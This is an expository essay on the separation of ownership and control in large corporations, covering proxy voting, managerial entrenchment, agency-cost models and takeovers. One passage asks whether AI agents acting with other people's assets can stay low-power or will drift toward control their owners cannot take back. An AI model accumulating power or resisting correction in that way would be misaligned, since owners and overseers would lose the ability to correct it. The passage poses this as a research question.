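# Separation of ownership and control, managerial entrenchment, and AI agents that own nothing

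## Who owns, who controls and who manages a large corporation

The separation of ownership and control means that one group of people has the main financial interest in a company and another group runs it. This is true of most large American companies with publicly traded shares. They may have hundreds of thousands of shareholders, few of whom take any part in decisions. The executives who decide what to build and which rivals to buy usually own a very small fraction of the shares. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made the subject famous in 1932 with their book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. Economists and lawyers have argued ever since about how much freedom this separation gives managers, how they use it and what limits it.

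### What shareholders, directors and executives may do

A corporation is a legal person that owns its factories, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. A share gives its holder a claim on what is left after the corporation has paid everyone else, and usually a vote, but no title to the corporation's property. Means (1931) gives the example of Henry Ford in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. People would ordinarily say that Ford owned many factories, but legally they belonged to a corporation in which he and his family held all the shares.

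The rules differ a little from state to state, and Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, is the usual reference. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Each director must be a "natural person" (a human being) but need not own shares unless the company's own rules require it. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, and courts defer to the business judgement of directors who fulfil those duties.

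Shareholders cannot give the board orders. They elect the directors and may remove them, and they vote on a short list of fundamental acts, such as mergers and changes to the charter (the company's founding document). The board is responsible for everything else and delegates most of it to a chief executive. Delaware's section on officers does not mention a chief executive and requires only the officers that the bylaws or a board resolution provide for. A chief executive therefore works with delegated authority, which is power to act with another party's resources, and that party has the right to revoke the power. The board can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. It also gets much of its information about the business from him and his staff, and the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them.

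### Elections and proxies

Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it, each share carries one vote, a quorum is half the shares plus one, and the candidates with the most votes win. Under this last rule, called plurality voting, an unopposed candidate "only needs one vote to be elected", according to *Spotlight on Proxy Matters*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of American securities markets. Shareholders who dislike the candidate can withhold their votes, which may embarrass the board but does not keep the candidate off it.

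Most large corporations now have some form of majority voting, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216*, part of an online law textbook. It describes one way to tighten the rule, in which a director submits an irrevocable resignation in advance that takes effect if he fails to win a set share of the vote.

Removing a director between elections is harder than electing one. It takes a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the director. A company may also divide its board into three classes and elect one class a year. Challengers then need two annual meetings to gain a majority of seats, even if they win every contest, and shareholders can remove directors before their terms end only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

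Hardly any shareholders attend these meetings. They vote by proxy, which means authorising someone else in writing to cast their votes. The company sends out the proxy card, and the people authorised are often members of its own management, according to *Shareholder Voting*, a guide on the SEC's site for investors. Most American investors hold their shares in "street name", meaning through a broker or bank. They fill in a voting instruction form, and the broker passes the vote on.

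A federal rule, Rule 14a-8, also lets a qualifying shareholder put an eligible proposal on the company's card, which saves the cost of a separate mailing. Such proposals are "almost always nonbinding", according to the Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals*, written on behalf of pension funds and other large investors that want to keep the rule. In September 2026 the commission proposed to abolish the rule, in the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), and leave the matter to state law and each company's own documents. It also proposed to change when management can vote the proxies it collects. At present a company loses its discretion to vote them on a shareholder proposal it has left off the card if the proposer independently canvasses enough shareholders. Under the new rule, according to Mondaq's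 *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*, the company would keep that discretion, except over the shares of holders who tick a box to refuse it.

### Interest, power and action

Economists before Means mostly wrote of owners and managers. Means thought that the word "owner" combined two things that had usually belonged to the same person, an interest in the enterprise and power over it. Someone has an interest if he can expect others to run the enterprise partly for his benefit, whether or not a court would enforce that expectation. Means gave the example of a child who inherits a business. The child has a large interest and almost no power, while the guardian has great power and little interest. People ordinarily say that the child owns the business and the guardian controls it.

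Means used "ownership" to mean having an interest in a firm, "control" to mean having power over it, and "management" to mean actually running it. A person can own a firm without doing anything, but has to act to be a manager. None of the three terms has a precise boundary. Even a lender or a clerk has some power over a firm, so Means limited "control" to the major powers. For practical purposes, he assigned it to whoever can actually choose the board of directors or a majority of it. Occasionally someone else has control, such as a bank that dictates policy to a company deeply in debt to it.

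He then distinguished five types of control:

1. Almost complete ownership: one person or a small group has all or nearly all the shares, like the Fords.
2. Majority control: one person or a small group has more than half the shares and so elects the board.
3. Control through a legal device: a special legal arrangement gives a group most of the votes without most of the investment.
4. Minority control: a group has a block of shares large enough to attract the further proxies it needs for a majority.
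5. Management control: no shareholder has a block large enough to dominate, and the managers choose the board.

Legal devices can give a person control of a corporation with little ownership. In a pyramid, a person owns just over half of one company, which owns just over half of the next. With n companies in the chain, he owns roughly (1/2)ⁿ of the property at the bottom, which is a quarter with two companies and a sixteenth with four, but he controls a majority at every level. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight major railroads with over two billion dollars of assets on an investment of less than twenty million. Non-voting shares have a similar effect. The investment bank Dillon Read held legal control of the carmaker Dodge Brothers, a concern of 130 million dollars, through voting shares that represented less than two and a quarter million. In a voting trust, shareholders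 hand their votes for a term of years to trustees, who need not own any shares.

Control of the first three kinds rests on a legal right to a majority of the votes. Minority and management control rest on fact rather than legal right, and the line between them is a matter of judgement. Means drew it at roughly 20 per cent of the shares when he sorted the 200 largest American companies by type of control. The Delaware Code now sets a stricter test for deals between a company and its dominant shareholder. Someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor a contractual right to choose a majority of the board counts as a controlling stockholder only with at least a third of the votes, managerial authority, and power equivalent to a majority holder's.

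### How managers come to choose their own successors

The Pennsylvania Railroad was Means's purest case of management control. At the end of 1929 its largest shareholder, a savings and loan association for the railroad's employees, held 0.34 per cent of the stock. The twenty largest shareholders, none of whom was a director or officer, together held 2.7 per cent.

In an election, one of these shareholders can stay away, attend and cast votes that will almost certainly change nothing, or sign the proxy card the company has sent him. If he signs, his votes go to a committee that management has picked, which votes for management's preferred candidates. If he does not, the committee has fewer votes but still no rival. Either way, Means wrote, the managers in office can "virtually dictate their own successors". The nearest parallel he could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects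 the cardinals and the cardinals select the next Pope.

A dissatisfied shareholder could organise a challenge, but he would pay the whole cost and receive only his own fraction of any improvement. Even if he is certain to win, a holder with a fraction *s* of the shares gains from a challenge that costs *c* only if it raises the value of the company by more than *c/s*. For the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad, the company's value would have had to rise by about 294 times his costs. The managers, meanwhile, can charge their defence to the company. Shareholders do revolt when things go badly enough. In 1929 a minority group threw out the management of the Childs restaurant chain. Opponents charged that the management had made itself unpopular by trying to turn the customers into vegetarians.

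Pension funds, investment funds and other institutions now hold most of the shares in American public companies, and the largest of them could in theory combine to put heavy pressure on executives. Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, a 2019 law review article, argues that they are still passive by default. He emphasizes index funds, which hold whatever is in a stock market index and compete by being simple and cheap. Like the railroad's shareholders, an index fund has little incentive to spend money on voting well, because competitors that hold the same shares would enjoy the same gain for nothing.

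Small investors still vote at low rates. In September 2025 the SEC's staff cleared a programme at the oil company Exxon Mobil that lets small shareholders sign up in advance to vote automatically as the board recommends, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025). The New York City Comptroller's office proposed that the programme also offer independent voting options, and its proposal won 23.5 per cent of the vote in May 2026, on the preliminary count in Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026).

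### The vocabulary of the dispute

Economists describe these relations in terms of principals and agents. An agent works on behalf of a principal and has some discretion in doing so. Directors are the agents of shareholders, and the chief executive is the agent of the board. Delegation involves some loss to the two sides even when it is worthwhile, and economists call this loss agency cost.

Entrenchment is a manager's ability to keep the job when the owners would do better with someone else. The word also covers the steps he takes to gain that ability. An entrenched manager may use his security in different ways. He may engage in empire building, which means enlarging the firm beyond the size that is best for its owners, by buying companies and building factories. Or he may prefer the quiet life and avoid effort, conflict and hard decisions such as closing a plant. In that case he buys and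 builds too little and leaves old plants running.

Researchers who want to know whether owners suffer need some measure of how well a company is run, and many use Tobin's Q, named after the economist James Tobin:

Q = market value of the firm ÷ replacement cost of its assets

A firm that investors value at 15 billion dollars, with assets that would cost 10 billion to replace, has a Q of 1.5. Good management is one possible reason for the difference. A valuable brand or a patent that the accounts leave out would also raise Q, so a high Q alone is weak evidence about the managers.

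### Having title, having control and keeping it

Legal title, working control and the ability to keep control are different things, and much confusion in this subject comes from treating them as one. The corporation holds legal title to a large company's assets, and keeps it no matter who controls the board. Working control is actual command of the business. On Wall Street the phrase meant a minority shareholder's dominance of a company, but a manager with no shares can have such command too. Often nobody knows whether he can keep it against his principal's wishes until somebody tries to take it back.

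In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. tried to remove Colonel Robert Stewart, the chairman of the Standard Oil Company of Indiana. Rockefeller held 14.5 per cent of the votes, which had given him substantial control for years. He asked Stewart to resign, but Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. The whole board backed Stewart, and the company declared a large stock dividend at a time that suited management. Rockefeller canvassed the shareholders at considerable expense and won with 59 per cent of all the votes. Stewart's position as manager had not given him enough control to keep his job, though Means doubted whether a man with less money and prestige than Rockefeller could have removed him.

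The trustees of the Interborough Rapid Transit Company, which ran trains in New York, were far safer. Their voting trust lasted five years, and its terms allowed five renewals, for thirty years in all, without further consent from the shareholders whose votes they held. Those in control can also use it to keep their positions when a threat appears. The managers of a Baltimore gas and electricity company, worried by a minority shareholder whose stake was growing, set up a voting trust, broke up the minority holding and dissolved the trust within a year.

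The same distinctions apply to a non-owning AI agent, an AI system that acts over many steps with other people's money, data or computers but has no legal title to them. Such an agent is low-power if it gains little lasting ability to command resources or resist correction beyond what its task requires. Guardians, trustees and hired managers do valuable work with assets they do not own, and people hope AI agents can do similar work without accumulating power. Can an AI agent do that work and stay low-power, or does working control over other people's assets tend to become control that the owners cannot take back?

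## The view that managers hold power without owning

Berle and Means thought that managers who owned almost nothing had come to control much of American industry, and that shareholders had little practical way to take control back. They argued that a large company, such as a national railroad, needs more capital than any one family can supply, so it sells shares to many thousands of people. Before long, a majority of the shares costs more than almost anyone can pay, and management therefore keeps choosing the board through the proxy system. Means compared this with the industrial revolution. The factory system had separated workers from control over their work, and the corporation was now separating owners from control over their property.

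The financier Clarence Mackay had run into the problem a generation earlier at the telephone company AT&T. Between 1905 and 1907 he bought about 5 per cent of the shares, four times as much as the next largest holder, and asked for representation on the board. The company's president replied that each director served all the stockholders and that giving any one holding its own representative was unwise. Mackay answered that on this theory it would be best if the directors owned no stock at all. He had little chance of winning a vote, because the directors voted the 36 per cent of the stock held in the company's own treasury and collected proxies for more. Lipartito and Morii tell this story in *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History* but warn against generalising from it, because AT&T had an exceptional number of shareholders and many American firms of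 the time still had substantial family ownership.

### The 200 largest companies

Means therefore needed a count. He took the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929, which were 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies. They had assets of 81.2 billion dollars, nearly half the total for all non-financial corporations. He then asked who ultimately controlled each one:

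| Type of control | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management control | 44% | 58% |
| Legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | 23% | 14% |
| Majority control | 5% | 2% |
| Almost complete ownership | 6% | 4% |
| In the hands of a receiver | 1% | negligible |

Management control accounted for a larger share of wealth than of companies because the biggest companies were the most likely to have scattered shareholders. Together, management control and the legal devices accounted for 65 per cent of the companies and 80 per cent of their wealth. People who owned half or more of the stock controlled only 6 per cent of the wealth. The railroads had the highest share of assets ultimately under management control, at 79 per cent.

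Means's purest case of management control, the Pennsylvania Railroad, is also the best documented. A committee of the House of Representatives had looked behind the names of brokers and nominees to find the real owners. No director or officer held as much as a tenth of one per cent of the stock. A director who spent 1,000 dollars of the railroad's money on something useless to it would have lost less than one dollar as a shareholder. The same management also set up a second company, the 90-million-dollar Pennroad Corporation, and placed its stock in a voting trust. It then invited the railroad's shareholders to supply the capital but gave them no votes.

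The Van Sweringen brothers controlled their railroads through a pyramid of companies, mostly by holding legal majorities along the chain, with a large minority stake at a few points. Their investment came to 51 per cent of the capital of the top company, 8 per cent of the next one down, less than 1 per cent of the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, and a quarter of 1 per cent of that railway's subsidiary. They could lose money on their shares, but unlike the Pennsylvania's managers, they did not depend on the goodwill of scattered shareholders.

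Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies in the table and described many of his other classifications as careful guesses. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, re-examined the roughly 88 companies classified as under management control. Only 21 of them qualified on direct evidence that nobody held 20 per cent of the votes. For some of the others, nobody knew who had control, and Berle and Means presumed that management did. The rest had a dominant shareholder that was itself a corporation under management control.

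This last group supports one part of the thesis and weakens another. The parent corporation's managers did have power over property, even though neither they nor anyone else was a dominant owner. But the managers of the company below it had a large shareholder watching them and could not simply choose their own successors.

### What managers want

Lipartito and Morii argue that later readers misunderstood Berle and Means. Berle and Means worried mainly that a few people could direct so much of society's wealth without answering for it, and less that managers might cheat shareholders of some profit. By the 1950s many writers thought this power was harmless or even useful. *Fortune*'s editors preferred the hired manager to the owner because they thought the manager, like other professional men, had a responsibility to society as a whole. Berle came to accept the large corporation, with workers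 and institutional shareholders as checks on its managers.

Economists studied the narrower question of how a manager with little stock would run a business. Norman Buchanan suggested in 1940 that executives would seek growth rather than profit, though he found little evidence of harm. Around 1960, William Baumol, Robin Marris and Oliver Williamson each built a formal model in which the manager has to satisfy the shareholders or the stock market up to some point and can do as he likes beyond it.

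Baumol's manager wants sales. In *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959), he proposed that executives try to make revenue as large as possible once profit reaches an acceptable minimum. Suppose a company with no competitors can sell *q* units at a price of 100 − *q*, and each unit costs 20 to make. (This *q* is a quantity of goods and has nothing to do with Tobin's Q.) Then:

revenue = 100*q* − *q*²

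profit = 80*q* − *q*² = 1,600 − (*q* − 40)²

The second form of the profit equation shows that profit peaks at 1,600, when the company makes 40 units. If the shareholders knew this, they would tell the manager to make 40. Suppose instead that they are content with 1,575. The manager can then move 5 units away from the best output, which lowers profit by 5², or 25. He makes 45 units rather than 35 because that brings in more revenue.

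| Output | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (best for the owners) | 60 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| 45 (Baumol's manager) | 55 | 2,475 | 1,575 |
| 50 (highest revenue) | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 |

The manager gains 75 in revenue and the owners lose 25 in profit. Small departures from maximum profit give him the most revenue for each unit of profit lost. The first extra unit of output adds 19 to revenue and reduces profit by only 1, so even shareholders who watch profits closely may not notice it. If they were willing to accept a profit below 1,500, he would still stop at 50 units, because revenue also falls beyond that point.

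Customers save 5 on each of the 40 units they would have bought anyway, which is 200, and gain another 12.5 on the five extra units. Their total gain of 212.5 is far more than the owners lose. A company without competitors produces less than is best for society, and a manager who likes sales partly corrects this. So evidence that managers depart from maximum profit may show a loss to shareholders, but it does not settle whether managers' power harms society as a whole.

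Baumol's model also differs from the ordinary one in what it predicts when fixed costs rise. If the company's rent goes up by 16, an owner who wants maximum profit still makes 40 units, because the rent is the same whatever he makes. Baumol's manager now has only 9 of profit to spare above the minimum, so he cuts output from 45 to 43 and raises the price from 55 to 57. In principle, one could therefore identify such managers by how they respond to a change in fixed costs.

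In *The Economic Theory of Managerial Capitalism* (1964), Marris argued that managers want their firm to grow because their pay, power and standing grow with it. Growth takes money that the firm could have paid out to shareholders, and the faster the firm expands, the worse its new projects tend to be. Beyond a certain rate of growth, the share price falls relative to the firm's assets. Eventually somebody may buy the company cheaply and dismiss the managers, so they choose the fastest growth that keeps this danger tolerable. Marris measured the danger by the ratio of a firm's market value to the book value of its assets, which is closely related to Tobin's Q. His model gives a reason for the limit on managers that Baumol had mostly assumed.

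In Williamson's work, published in 1963 and 1964, the manager likes to spend on a larger staff, comfortable offices and investments of his own choosing. In the company above, he could leave output at 40, earn 1,600, spend 25 on assistants he does not need and report 1,575, and customers would gain nothing. When business turns bad, he can dismiss the extra assistants and restore much of the profit with little effect on production, so sudden cuts at headquarters may be a sign of earlier waste.

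Baumol's manager and Williamson's both report a profit of 1,575. A shareholder who sees that figure in the accounts cannot tell whether the manager has overproduced, overspent or done as well as anyone could, unless the shareholder knows what customers would have paid at other levels of output. This lack of information explains managerial freedom better than small shareholdings alone do, because it also applies to a large shareholder who has the votes.

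There are two main doubts about these models. First, Marris himself pointed out that nothing in traditional capitalism requires an owner who runs his own business to want only money. Such an owner may keep his sons on the payroll or refuse to close the original factory. A hired manager, who has a duty to look after other people's money, may pursue profit more single-mindedly. Second, Stigler and Friedland (1983), in *The Literature of Economics*, used data from the 1930s to test whether the type of control affected executive pay or profits, and found no clear effect. This is evidence against large losses to shareholders, but weaker evidence against small ones, because a classification based on so many guesses would blur any real difference between the two groups of companies.

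### How scattered the shares are

All three models assume that no shareholder is strong enough to insist on the full 1,600. Researchers have repeatedly tried to check this assumption for large companies, and their answers depend heavily on what they count as a strong shareholder.

The Temporary National Economic Committee, a body set up by Congress and President Roosevelt, had legal power to collect the data that Means lacked. In 1940 it reported the holdings of the twenty largest shareholders in each of the 200 largest non-financial companies. It found a centre of control in 139 of them, including 77 controlled by families. The economist Robert Gordon reviewed the same figures in 1945, leaving out 24 companies that were really parts of others. He concluded that probably less than a third of the companies were controlled by a small, compact group through the size of its holdings. He also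 noticed that many of the committee's "dominant groups" consisted of two or more families or corporations with separate holdings. Shareholdings alone do not show whether such holders act together, because that depends on their relations with one another.

Berle and Means's description fitted large companies better after the Second World War than when they wrote it. By 1950, according to research that Cheffins cites, at least three-quarters of the chief executives and chairmen of large companies owned less than 1 per cent of the votes. Robert Larner repeated Berle and Means's study for 1963, treating a holding of 10 per cent, rather than 20, as enough for control. He still found no owner or group of owners in control of 169 of the 200 largest companies. Studies with a 5 per cent cut-off often reached the opposite conclusion. Lawrence Pedersen and William Tabb, for example, found a single holder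 of at least 5 per cent in 64 per cent of large companies in 1970.

A 5 per cent stake seems too small to give control. Mackay's 5 per cent did not get him a seat at AT&T, and even John D. Rockefeller Jr., with 14.5 per cent, had to fight an expensive campaign to remove one chairman. But a shareholder can matter without control. According to VoxEU's *The role of blockholders in governance*, a company with a million shareholders may still have good oversight if just one of them has a stake large enough to make monitoring worthwhile. Economists call such a shareholder a blockholder and usually set the threshold at 5 per cent.

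In *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States*, Holderness (2009) took a random sample of 375 companies listed on American stock exchanges in 1995 and collected their ownership data by hand from official filings. Ninety-six per cent had at least one large shareholder, or blockholder. On average, a company's blockholders together owned 39 per cent of its stock, and the largest block was 26 per cent. In just over half of the companies with blockholders, the largest one was a family. By some of his measures, ownership was more concentrated in the United States than in other countries, although most writers had thought American ownership was widely dispersed.

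Cheffins and Bank replied that a random sample of listed companies consists mostly of small ones, and ownership varies greatly with company size. Another study of 1995, which Holderness also co-wrote, covered 4,202 companies and found that directors and officers owned 21 per cent of the shares on average, but only 1.5 per cent in the largest 420. Among the 500 largest companies in a further study, 61 per cent had no shareholder with as much as 10 per cent of the shares, and 86 per cent had none with as much as 20 per cent.

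They also doubted Holderness's figures for small companies, but with less success. Marco Becht had covered nearly all the companies on the two main exchanges and found that 49 per cent on one and 42 per cent on the other had no blockholder, compared with Holderness's 4 per cent. Company size cannot explain this gap, because the two men studied much the same population. But Becht relied on a commercial database, while Holderness read the filings himself and may have found blocks missing from the database.

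Cheffins and Bank also cited Standard & Poor's indices of medium-sized and small companies. In 2004 only 30 per cent of the medium-sized companies and 36 per cent of the small ones had large "strategic" holdings, such as those of founders, directors or other corporations. But to enter these indices a company needed at least half its shares in public hands, which excluded many companies with the most concentrated ownership. The count also left out blocks held by investment institutions, which Holderness included.

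The two sides are partly answering different questions. Most American public companies probably have a large shareholder, and Holderness's evidence for this is good even if 96 per cent is too high. But most stock-market wealth is probably in very large companies with no dominant holder. When Cheffins and Bank wrote, the companies in the S&P 500 index were little more than a tenth of those listed on the two main exchanges but had about three-quarters of the market's value. Berle and Means made their claim about the largest companies, and for those companies it holds up fairly well.

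Legal devices still produce exceptions among the largest companies. When Facebook went public in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg kept control through a class of shares with extra votes. In 2017, the technology company Snap sold shares with no votes to the public. Such companies attract attention but are a small minority. Cheffins reports that a 2016 count of the 1,500 companies in Standard & Poor's main indices found 105 with a controlling shareholder. In 78 of these, control came from unequal classes of shares.

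### Large funds with other people's shares

Investment institutions have changed the pattern of share ownership more than founders have. Households owned 46 per cent of American corporate stock in 2000 and 36 per cent in 2008, and much of the rest was in funds that vote on behalf of savers. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), by the lawyers Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, estimates that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together held about a fifth of the shares of the average S&P 500 company in 2017. The three managers cast about a quarter of the votes, because many other shareholders did not vote. Means would have put a single investor with a fifth of the shares on the borderline for minority control.

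This has led some to conclude that ownership is more concentrated now than in 1932. Bebchuk, Hirst and Alma Cohen argued this by comparing modern companies with those Berle and Means studied, but they left out companies with a dominant shareholder. Cheffins objects that such companies were a majority of the original 200 and are rare among large firms today. He thinks including them would almost certainly show that ownership of large companies is more dispersed now than it was then.

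Bank trust departments managed shares for their customers, and in 1968 a congressional report found that at nearly a third of 650 large companies, one of 49 leading banks held 5 per cent or more of the shares. Some writers concluded that bankers now ruled American industry, but the trust departments seldom opposed management and generally sold the shares if they were unhappy. A bank that used its customers' shares to help its own lending business risked a lawsuit, and one that invested for control rather than return risked losing the customers. Many kept their holdings below 10 per cent of a company to avoid entanglements.

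An index fund cannot sell its shares in a company it dislikes while the company stays in the index, but it still has little reason to spend money on voting. According to a survey that Cheffins cites, even the most active among institutional investors of all kinds spent less than 0.005 per cent of the assets they managed on such work in the late 1990s, or less than 50,000 dollars a year for every billion dollars managed.

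The fund managers who cast these votes do not own the shares either. If a company's value rises because they opposed a bad merger, nearly all the gain goes to the savers whose money they manage. A saver in an index fund therefore depends on fund managers with little ownership to supervise company managers with little ownership, and both groups know far more than the saver does about what they are doing.

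## The view that contracts and markets limit what managers can take

Some economists thought that Berle and Means had overlooked how investors would respond. If managers could take whatever they liked, investors would pay very little for shares, so anyone who wanted to sell shares would have a reason to first limit what managers could take. Jensen and Meckling (1976) modeled this argument in *Theory of the Firm*.

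Jensen and Meckling taught at the University of Rochester. According to Gindis (2020), in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, they set out to write a provocative lecture supporting Milton Friedman's view that executives should serve the shareholders by making as much profit as possible. They soon decided they could not claim that companies really do this, because companies consist of people who each look after their own interests. A colleague told them that accountants had discussed the same problem for decades under the name of stewardship. The *Bell Journal of Economics* rejected their paper, which later became one of the most cited in economics. Its most surprising result concerns who pays for the conflict between managers and shareholders.

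### The owner who sells half his company

Suppose a man owns and manages a company that would be worth 2,000 if he took nothing from it but his salary. He can also spend the company's money on things he enjoys at work, such as thick carpets, a larger computer than the business needs, or supplies bought from friends. Economists call these perquisites. If they cost the company *F*, they are worth 20√*F* to him, so he values the first ones highly and later ones less and less. Leaving aside his salary, which stays the same throughout, his total wealth as sole owner is:

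wealth = 2,000 − *F* + 20√*F*

One more unit of perquisites costs him 1 and is worth 10/√*F* to him, so he stops at *F* = 100. The company is then worth 1,900, the perquisites are worth 200 to him, and his wealth is 2,100. Nobody has a reason to object, since he pays for the perquisites himself.

Now he sells half the shares to outsiders and stays on as manager. The shares carry no votes, so the outsiders cannot dismiss him, and they cannot yet check what he spends. A unit of perquisites still costs the company 1, but it costs him only 0.5. He therefore keeps adding perquisites until 10/√*F* falls to 0.5, at *F* = 400, and the company is worth 1,600.

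If the buyers expected him to go on taking 100, they would pay 950 for shares that turned out to be worth 800. He would have 950 in cash, 800 in shares and 400 in perquisites, or 2,150 in all. He would have gained 50 at their expense. But buyers who understand his position expect him to take 400, so they pay only 800. He then has 800 in cash, 800 in shares and 400 in perquisites, or 2,000 in all. He has lost 100, and the buyers have lost nothing.

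The loss arises because the extra perquisites cost the company 300 and are worth only 200 to him. He would be better off if he could credibly promise to take no more than 100, but the buyers know he would have no reason to keep that promise after the sale.

If he keeps a fraction *α* of the shares, he takes 100/*α*² and loses 100(1/*α* − 1)² compared with being sole owner. The loss is less than 1 if he keeps 95 per cent and about 6 if he keeps 80 per cent, but 900 if he keeps 25 per cent. If he keeps less than about 22 per cent, he takes the entire 2,000 and the shares are worthless.

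Most chief executives of large companies own far less than 22 per cent, yet their companies' shares are worth a great deal, so something other than ownership must be limiting what they take. Jensen and Meckling acknowledged that they had not yet worked out how their analysis applied to very large corporations whose managers own little or no stock. Their model is a good description of a founder selling his first shares, but it would need substantial additions to describe a company like the Pennsylvania Railroad.

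They also thought perquisites were probably not the most important source of conflict. A manager with a smaller stake has less reason to put effort into finding profitable new ventures or learning about new technology. This is harder for an auditor to detect than an expensive carpet, because a venture the manager never looked for doesn't appear in the accounts.

### The three parts of agency cost

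The seller bears the loss of 100, so he gains by accepting any check on himself that removes the loss and costs less than 100. Suppose the outsiders can hold his perquisites to 225 by spending 20 of the company's money on audits, or to 100 with closer checks that cost 60.

| Arrangement | Perquisites | Value of the company | Manager's total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 100 | 1,900 | 2,100 |
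| Sells half, no checks | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Sells half, audits cost 20 | 225 | 1,755 | 2,055 |
| Sells half, closer checks cost 60 | 100 | 1,840 | 2,040 |

The cheaper audits are best for the manager, even though they let him take more than he would as sole owner, because preventing the last 125 of perquisites is not worth the extra 40 it would cost.

Jensen and Meckling defined agency cost as the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss. Monitoring is what the principal spends to watch and restrict the agent, including through audits, budgets and pay rules. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee his own good behaviour, for example by hiring an outside auditor or accepting a contract that limits what he may decide. Such a contract has a cost even if no money changes hands, because it may stop him from taking a good opportunity. The residual loss is the harm that remains despite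 monitoring and bonding. With the cheaper audits, agency cost is 45, of which 20 is monitoring and 25 is residual loss. If the manager paid the auditor the 20 himself, it would count as bonding and his wealth would still be 2,055.

Once the outsiders own their half, they would prefer the closer monitoring, which raises the value of that half from 877.5 to 920. The contract therefore has to specify how much monitoring they may do. If this limit were vague, a founder might do better to refuse monitoring altogether.

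The owner may have good reason to sell despite a loss of 45. If he uses the 877.5 he receives to finance a project worth 1,000, he gains more than he loses. For this reason, Jensen and Meckling denied that agency cost was evidence of inefficiency. They said that treating it as such was like calling the world inefficient because iron ore is not free. Agency cost is wasteful only if some practical arrangement would reduce it by more than the arrangement itself costs.

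He could also borrow the money and keep all the shares, but nobody will lend 100 million dollars to a man who has put in 10,000 of his own. He would be tempted to gamble on projects with a small chance of a huge payoff, since he would keep most of any gain and his creditors would bear most of any loss. Lenders therefore impose restrictions of their own, and debt has agency costs just as shares do.

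### Buying the company to replace its managers

Scattered shareholders can sell their shares without organising. Their sales lower the share price, which makes the kind of takeover that Marris's managers fear more likely. Henry Manne argued in *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (1965, reprinted in 2009) that control of a company is a valuable asset, apart from any economies of scale or monopoly profits, and that many mergers happen because somebody wants to buy that control. In his view, the market for corporate control gives small shareholders the power and protection that Berle and Means thought they had lost.

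*Maximum Maximization*, a post on the economics blog *Bet On It*, gives an example. A company earns 50 million dollars a year, and at an interest rate of 5 per cent it is worth 1 billion. With a better chief executive it would earn 100 million. A raider buys 50.1 per cent of the shares for 501 million and replaces the chief executive, and his shares are soon worth about twice what he paid.

This assumes the shareholders sell to him at the old price. A small shareholder who expects the raider to succeed would rather keep his shares, because they will double in value whether or not he sells. Burkart and Lee (2015), in *Hedge Fund Activism vs. Hostile Takeover Bids*, describe this as one half of a dual free-rider problem. Scattered shareholders refuse to sell unless the price includes the full expected improvement, and those who keep their shares pay none of the cost of achieving it. If everyone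 holds out, the raider pays a billion dollars for shares worth a billion and loses whatever he spent on the bid.

A bidder can still profit from shares that he bought quietly beforehand. If he bought 5 per cent of the company at the old price, he gains 50 million on those shares and can afford a bid that costs less than that. Likewise, a shareholder who pays for a challenge at the annual meeting profits only if the gain on his own shares exceeds the cost of the challenge.

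Manne's argument also depends on the share price reflecting how well managers perform. According to Lehn (1999), in *Some Observations on Henry Manne's Contributions to Financial Economics*, Manne knew the objection that most people trade without reliable information, and replied that better-informed traders eventually determine the price. Lehn thinks later research has confirmed the basic idea.

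But even an accurate share price can hide bad management. Suppose investors in the blog's company think there is a 60 per cent chance that a raider will soon arrive and pay its full potential value of 2 billion. The company is then worth 1.6 billion today, although the old chief executive still runs it and it still earns half of what it could. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports research that found a large effect of this kind. Share prices already reflected expected takeovers, so they were a poor sign of whether investors thought a firm was badly managed. A board that looked only at the share price could therefore overrate its chief executive.

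The evidence on whether takeovers discipline managers is mixed. Lehn reports that the targets of hostile bids (bids that the target's board opposes) generally had low market values compared with the book value of their assets, and had often spent spare cash on unprofitable projects. He also cites a study by Mary Schranz, which found that ownership of banks became more concentrated in states that restricted takeovers, as one would expect if large shareholders can partly replace raiders in disciplining managers. But *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a law review survey of the research on mergers, concludes that the market for corporate control produces no meaningful benefits as a check on managers.

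Studies of completed takeovers may miss the main benefit of takeovers, because they leave out managers who ran their companies well to avoid a bid. But the threat of a bid probably does not prevent moderate waste. If shareholders will not sell for less than 30 per cent above the market price, a bidder has to raise the company's value by more than 30 per cent to make a profit. Managers whose removal would raise it by only 20 per cent therefore have little to fear from a bid.

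### Managers who may want another job

Eugene Fama's article *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980) centres on the idea that a chief executive with no shares still has a reputation to lose. Employers base a manager's pay partly on his past performance. If he wastes money and his future pay falls by enough, he pays for the waste himself. Fama called this settling up. He also thought that managers watch one another. Ambitious subordinates have a reason to expose a failing superior, because they might get his job and because his failure damages their own prospects.

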